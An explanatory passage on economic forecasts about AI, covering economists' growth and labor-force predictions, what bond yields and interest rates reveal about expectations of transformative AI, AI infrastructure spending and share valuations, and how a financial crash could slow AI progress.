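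Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, similar to those LEAP's panelists considered. On average, economists put the chance of slow progress at 39 percent, moderate at 47 percent and rapid at 14 percent. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table gives the economists' median forecasts, first with everything taken into account and then assuming rapid progress.

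| | Recent level | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

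The growth figures are averages over the five years before each date. One extra percentage point of growth would make the American economy 25 percent larger by 2050 than in the main forecast. Economists expect workers' pay to make up 45 percent of output in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 50 percent in their main forecast. Combining these medians implies that total pay would still be about 13 percent higher than in the main forecast.

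Much of the fall in the share of adults in the labor force is due to population aging rather than AI. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which 59.2 percent of adults are still in the labor force in 2050. The share is 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario, a difference of about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. The median doesn't show how unsure the economists were of this forecast. Their pooled answers give about a one-in-seven chance that the share would be below 45 percent.

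Economists see a 61 percent chance of at least moderate AI progress but expect growth to stay near 2.5 percent. That is still fairly optimistic, since eight of nine other forecasts for the same years, from bodies such as the Federal Reserve and the IMF, were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. To explain why they didn't forecast faster growth, the economists most often cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, aging, and shortages of power and chips. Karger and colleagues concede that the survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to it.

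People who work on AI gave higher figures, with a median of 5.3 percent growth by 2050 if progress is rapid. In LEAP's mid-2026 survey, which covered all rich countries, the median expert similarly expected growth to reach 5 percent in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent growth, which would double an economy in just over seven years.

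Poorer countries would gain less. They grew by 4.4 percent in 2025. Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expected them to grow by close to 6 percent in 2050, about as fast as in the 2000s. Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring factories back to rich countries and remove the jobs through which poor countries have usually developed.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

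Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how much the same AI would affect growth. Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagreed mainly about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
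| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects was more than fifty times as large as disagreement about its progress. The pattern was similar for the labor force and for inequality, and in the 2050 forecasts. If this finding is right, news of a more capable model should do little to reduce disagreement among economists, and better evidence on how firms use AI should do more.

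The method probably exaggerates the contrast, especially for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Suppose two economists both assume rapid progress until then, but one expects it to stop there and the other expects superintelligence in 2035. Their forecasts for 2050 will differ because they disagree about AI, yet the calculation counts the difference as disagreement about AI's economic effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have pictured different abilities when they read the same scenario. They surveyed few people with extreme expectations, too. The survey is good evidence that economists disagree about how economies absorb technology, but it doesn't settle the dispute between economists and people who expect AGI by 2030.

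### What interest rates suggest about explosive growth

Bond prices provide another kind of forecast, made by people with money at stake. In an online post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected AI to transform the economy soon would push up long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be far richer in 2040 have little reason to save and good reason to borrow now, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), shows that fear of extinction has the same effect, because people have little reason to save if they expect to die before they can spend the money.

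In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*, where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth in consumption, *γ* is how strongly people dislike consuming much more at one time than another, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, 2 percent growth gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and 10 percent growth gives 11 percent.

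Real investors aren't certain of either, and uncertainty weakens the signal more than expected. In the next table, growth either stays at 2 percent for 30 years or jumps to 10 percent after the first ten years.

| Chance of the jump | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| One in three | 4.0% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| Certain | 8.3% |

A one-in-three chance of explosive growth adds only one percentage point to the bond's yield. People buy the bond mainly because they will need the money if explosive growth doesn't happen, so its price stays fairly high unless such growth is almost certain.

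When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. By August 2026, real borrowing costs in the major economies were the highest in more than a decade (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year American real rate was 2.91 percent on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and the 30-year real rate was 2.66 percent in April (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). Before adjusting for inflation, the 30-year rate was about 5.3 percent on November 23, nearly half a point higher than at the start of the year (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026).

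These rates are still ordinary. Even at its peak in the fall, the 10-year rate before adjusting for inflation was at a level last seen in 2002, when hardly anyone expected explosive growth. Bond investors as a group are clearly not confident that such growth will arrive by the mid-2030s.

### Has AI raised interest rates at all?

Economists disagree about how much of the recent rise in US Treasury yields comes from AI. The bank ING attributes about a fifth of it to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Krugman (2026), in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds*, guesses that the AI investment boom is the main cause and that inflation after the Iran war contributed. Robin Brooks blames the American budget deficit in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*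 (2026).

Even if Krugman's explanation is correct, it is not evidence that explosive growth is coming. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centers compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises interest rates today whether or not the data centers turn out to be a mistake.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied interest rates on American bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some long-term bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI had made investors expect faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus predicted an earlier date for AGI.

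Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because releases of AI models moved the price of assets that have no direct link to AI. In the textbook model, though, a fall in bond yields means that investors expected slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Yields could also fall with faster growth if the gains went mostly to rich people, who save much of their income and buy bonds with it, or if a richer economy made government debt safer. The data don't show which explanation is right.

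The total effect may also be small. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that interest rates fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of models that anyone can download. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (2026), Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in estimates of the long-run real interest rate around AI releases since 2020. These estimates rose by about one percentage point over the whole period but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI releases. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained. Their method would miss a belief in AI that builds gradually between releases.

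Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory because growth can bring new goods, not just more of the same ones. If AI leads to a treatment in 2040 that adds ten healthy years to a person's life, a dollar may be worth more then than today, so people have a reason to save for it. By contrast, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that rates could rise well before any breakthrough, as people compete to own a share of the future AI economy.

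Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who raised his estimate of the long-run rate slightly because of higher productivity. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

Interest rates are useful for ruling out the extreme case in which investors are nearly sure of explosive growth within ten years. They can't show whether investors put the chance at 5 percent or 25 percent, because rates would differ by less than a percentage point between the two, and deficits or inflation can easily move them that much.

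### What share prices and spending suggest

Companies' spending suggests far more optimism. Wachter and Wachter (2026) treat this spending as a forecast, since firms build data centers only if they expect to sell their output. Investment by the five firms that dominate AI infrastructure was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026.

If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 percent, one year's spending of $755 billion has to bring in about $200 billion a year. Five years of such spending would have to bring in about $1 trillion a year. Acemoglu's gain of 0.66 percent would be worth roughly $200 billion a year to a $30 trillion American economy. The firms also sell abroad, can take business from other companies, and don't spend all of this on AI, but if Acemoglu is right, much of the money will probably never earn an adequate return.

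Share prices are harder to interpret than spending. Investors may pay a high price because they expect large profits, are caught up in a bubble, or want insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which an AI system wrote except for the preface, explores the insurance motive. Someone who fears losing her income to AI might buy shares in AI companies because they would pay off if that happened. She would accept a high price even if she thought it unlikely, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

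In late 2025, LEAP's experts were less optimistic about AI companies than stock market investors were. Leading AI companies were then worth $14.2 million per employee, and the median expert expected that figure to reach $20 million by the end of 2030, according to FRI. That is growth of about 7 percent a year. Some panelists wrote that the high valuations and the rush to build data centers were signs of a bubble.

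### How a crash could delay AI

AI companies and governments are selling more bonds, and Robertson warned in August 2026 that the rise in real borrowing costs could threaten share prices and economic growth. Circular financing, in which a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips, would add to the danger. If the AI company's sales then disappoint, the chipmaker loses both a customer and an investment.

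Disappointing demand for AI is more dangerous when companies have borrowed to build data centers. If a company has used its own profits, low demand hurts mainly its shareholders, but if it has borrowed, it may fail to repay banks, insurers and pension funds, which may then lend less to everyone. Higher interest rates add to the strain on borrowers. If investors came to expect explosive growth, rates would rise and make every new data center more expensive to finance.

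A crash would slow AI's progress mainly through the supply of chips. The amount of computing power sold has recently been growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales fell by half and stayed there for two years, total computing power would grow only 1.6-fold in that time instead of more than sixfold, leaving it about a year and a half behind. Companies that rely on investors' money would also have to cut research, while Google could keep paying for it from advertising.

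The timing of a crash matters too. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which optimistic investors pay for equipment that later makes everyone more productive. If investors lose confidence early, companies stop building and the economy returns to where it started. If they lose it after companies have built enough, share prices fall but the equipment remains and wages end up higher. The model fits AI less well than railways because chips become outdated within several years, although the buildings and power connections last much longer.

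Hospitals, law firms and film studios could keep using existing models after a crash, perhaps at lower prices if data centers had spare capacity. A crash in the next few years would therefore probably delay superintelligence more than the spread of AI through ordinary work, unless it caused a recession deep enough to stop firms from investing in anything new.
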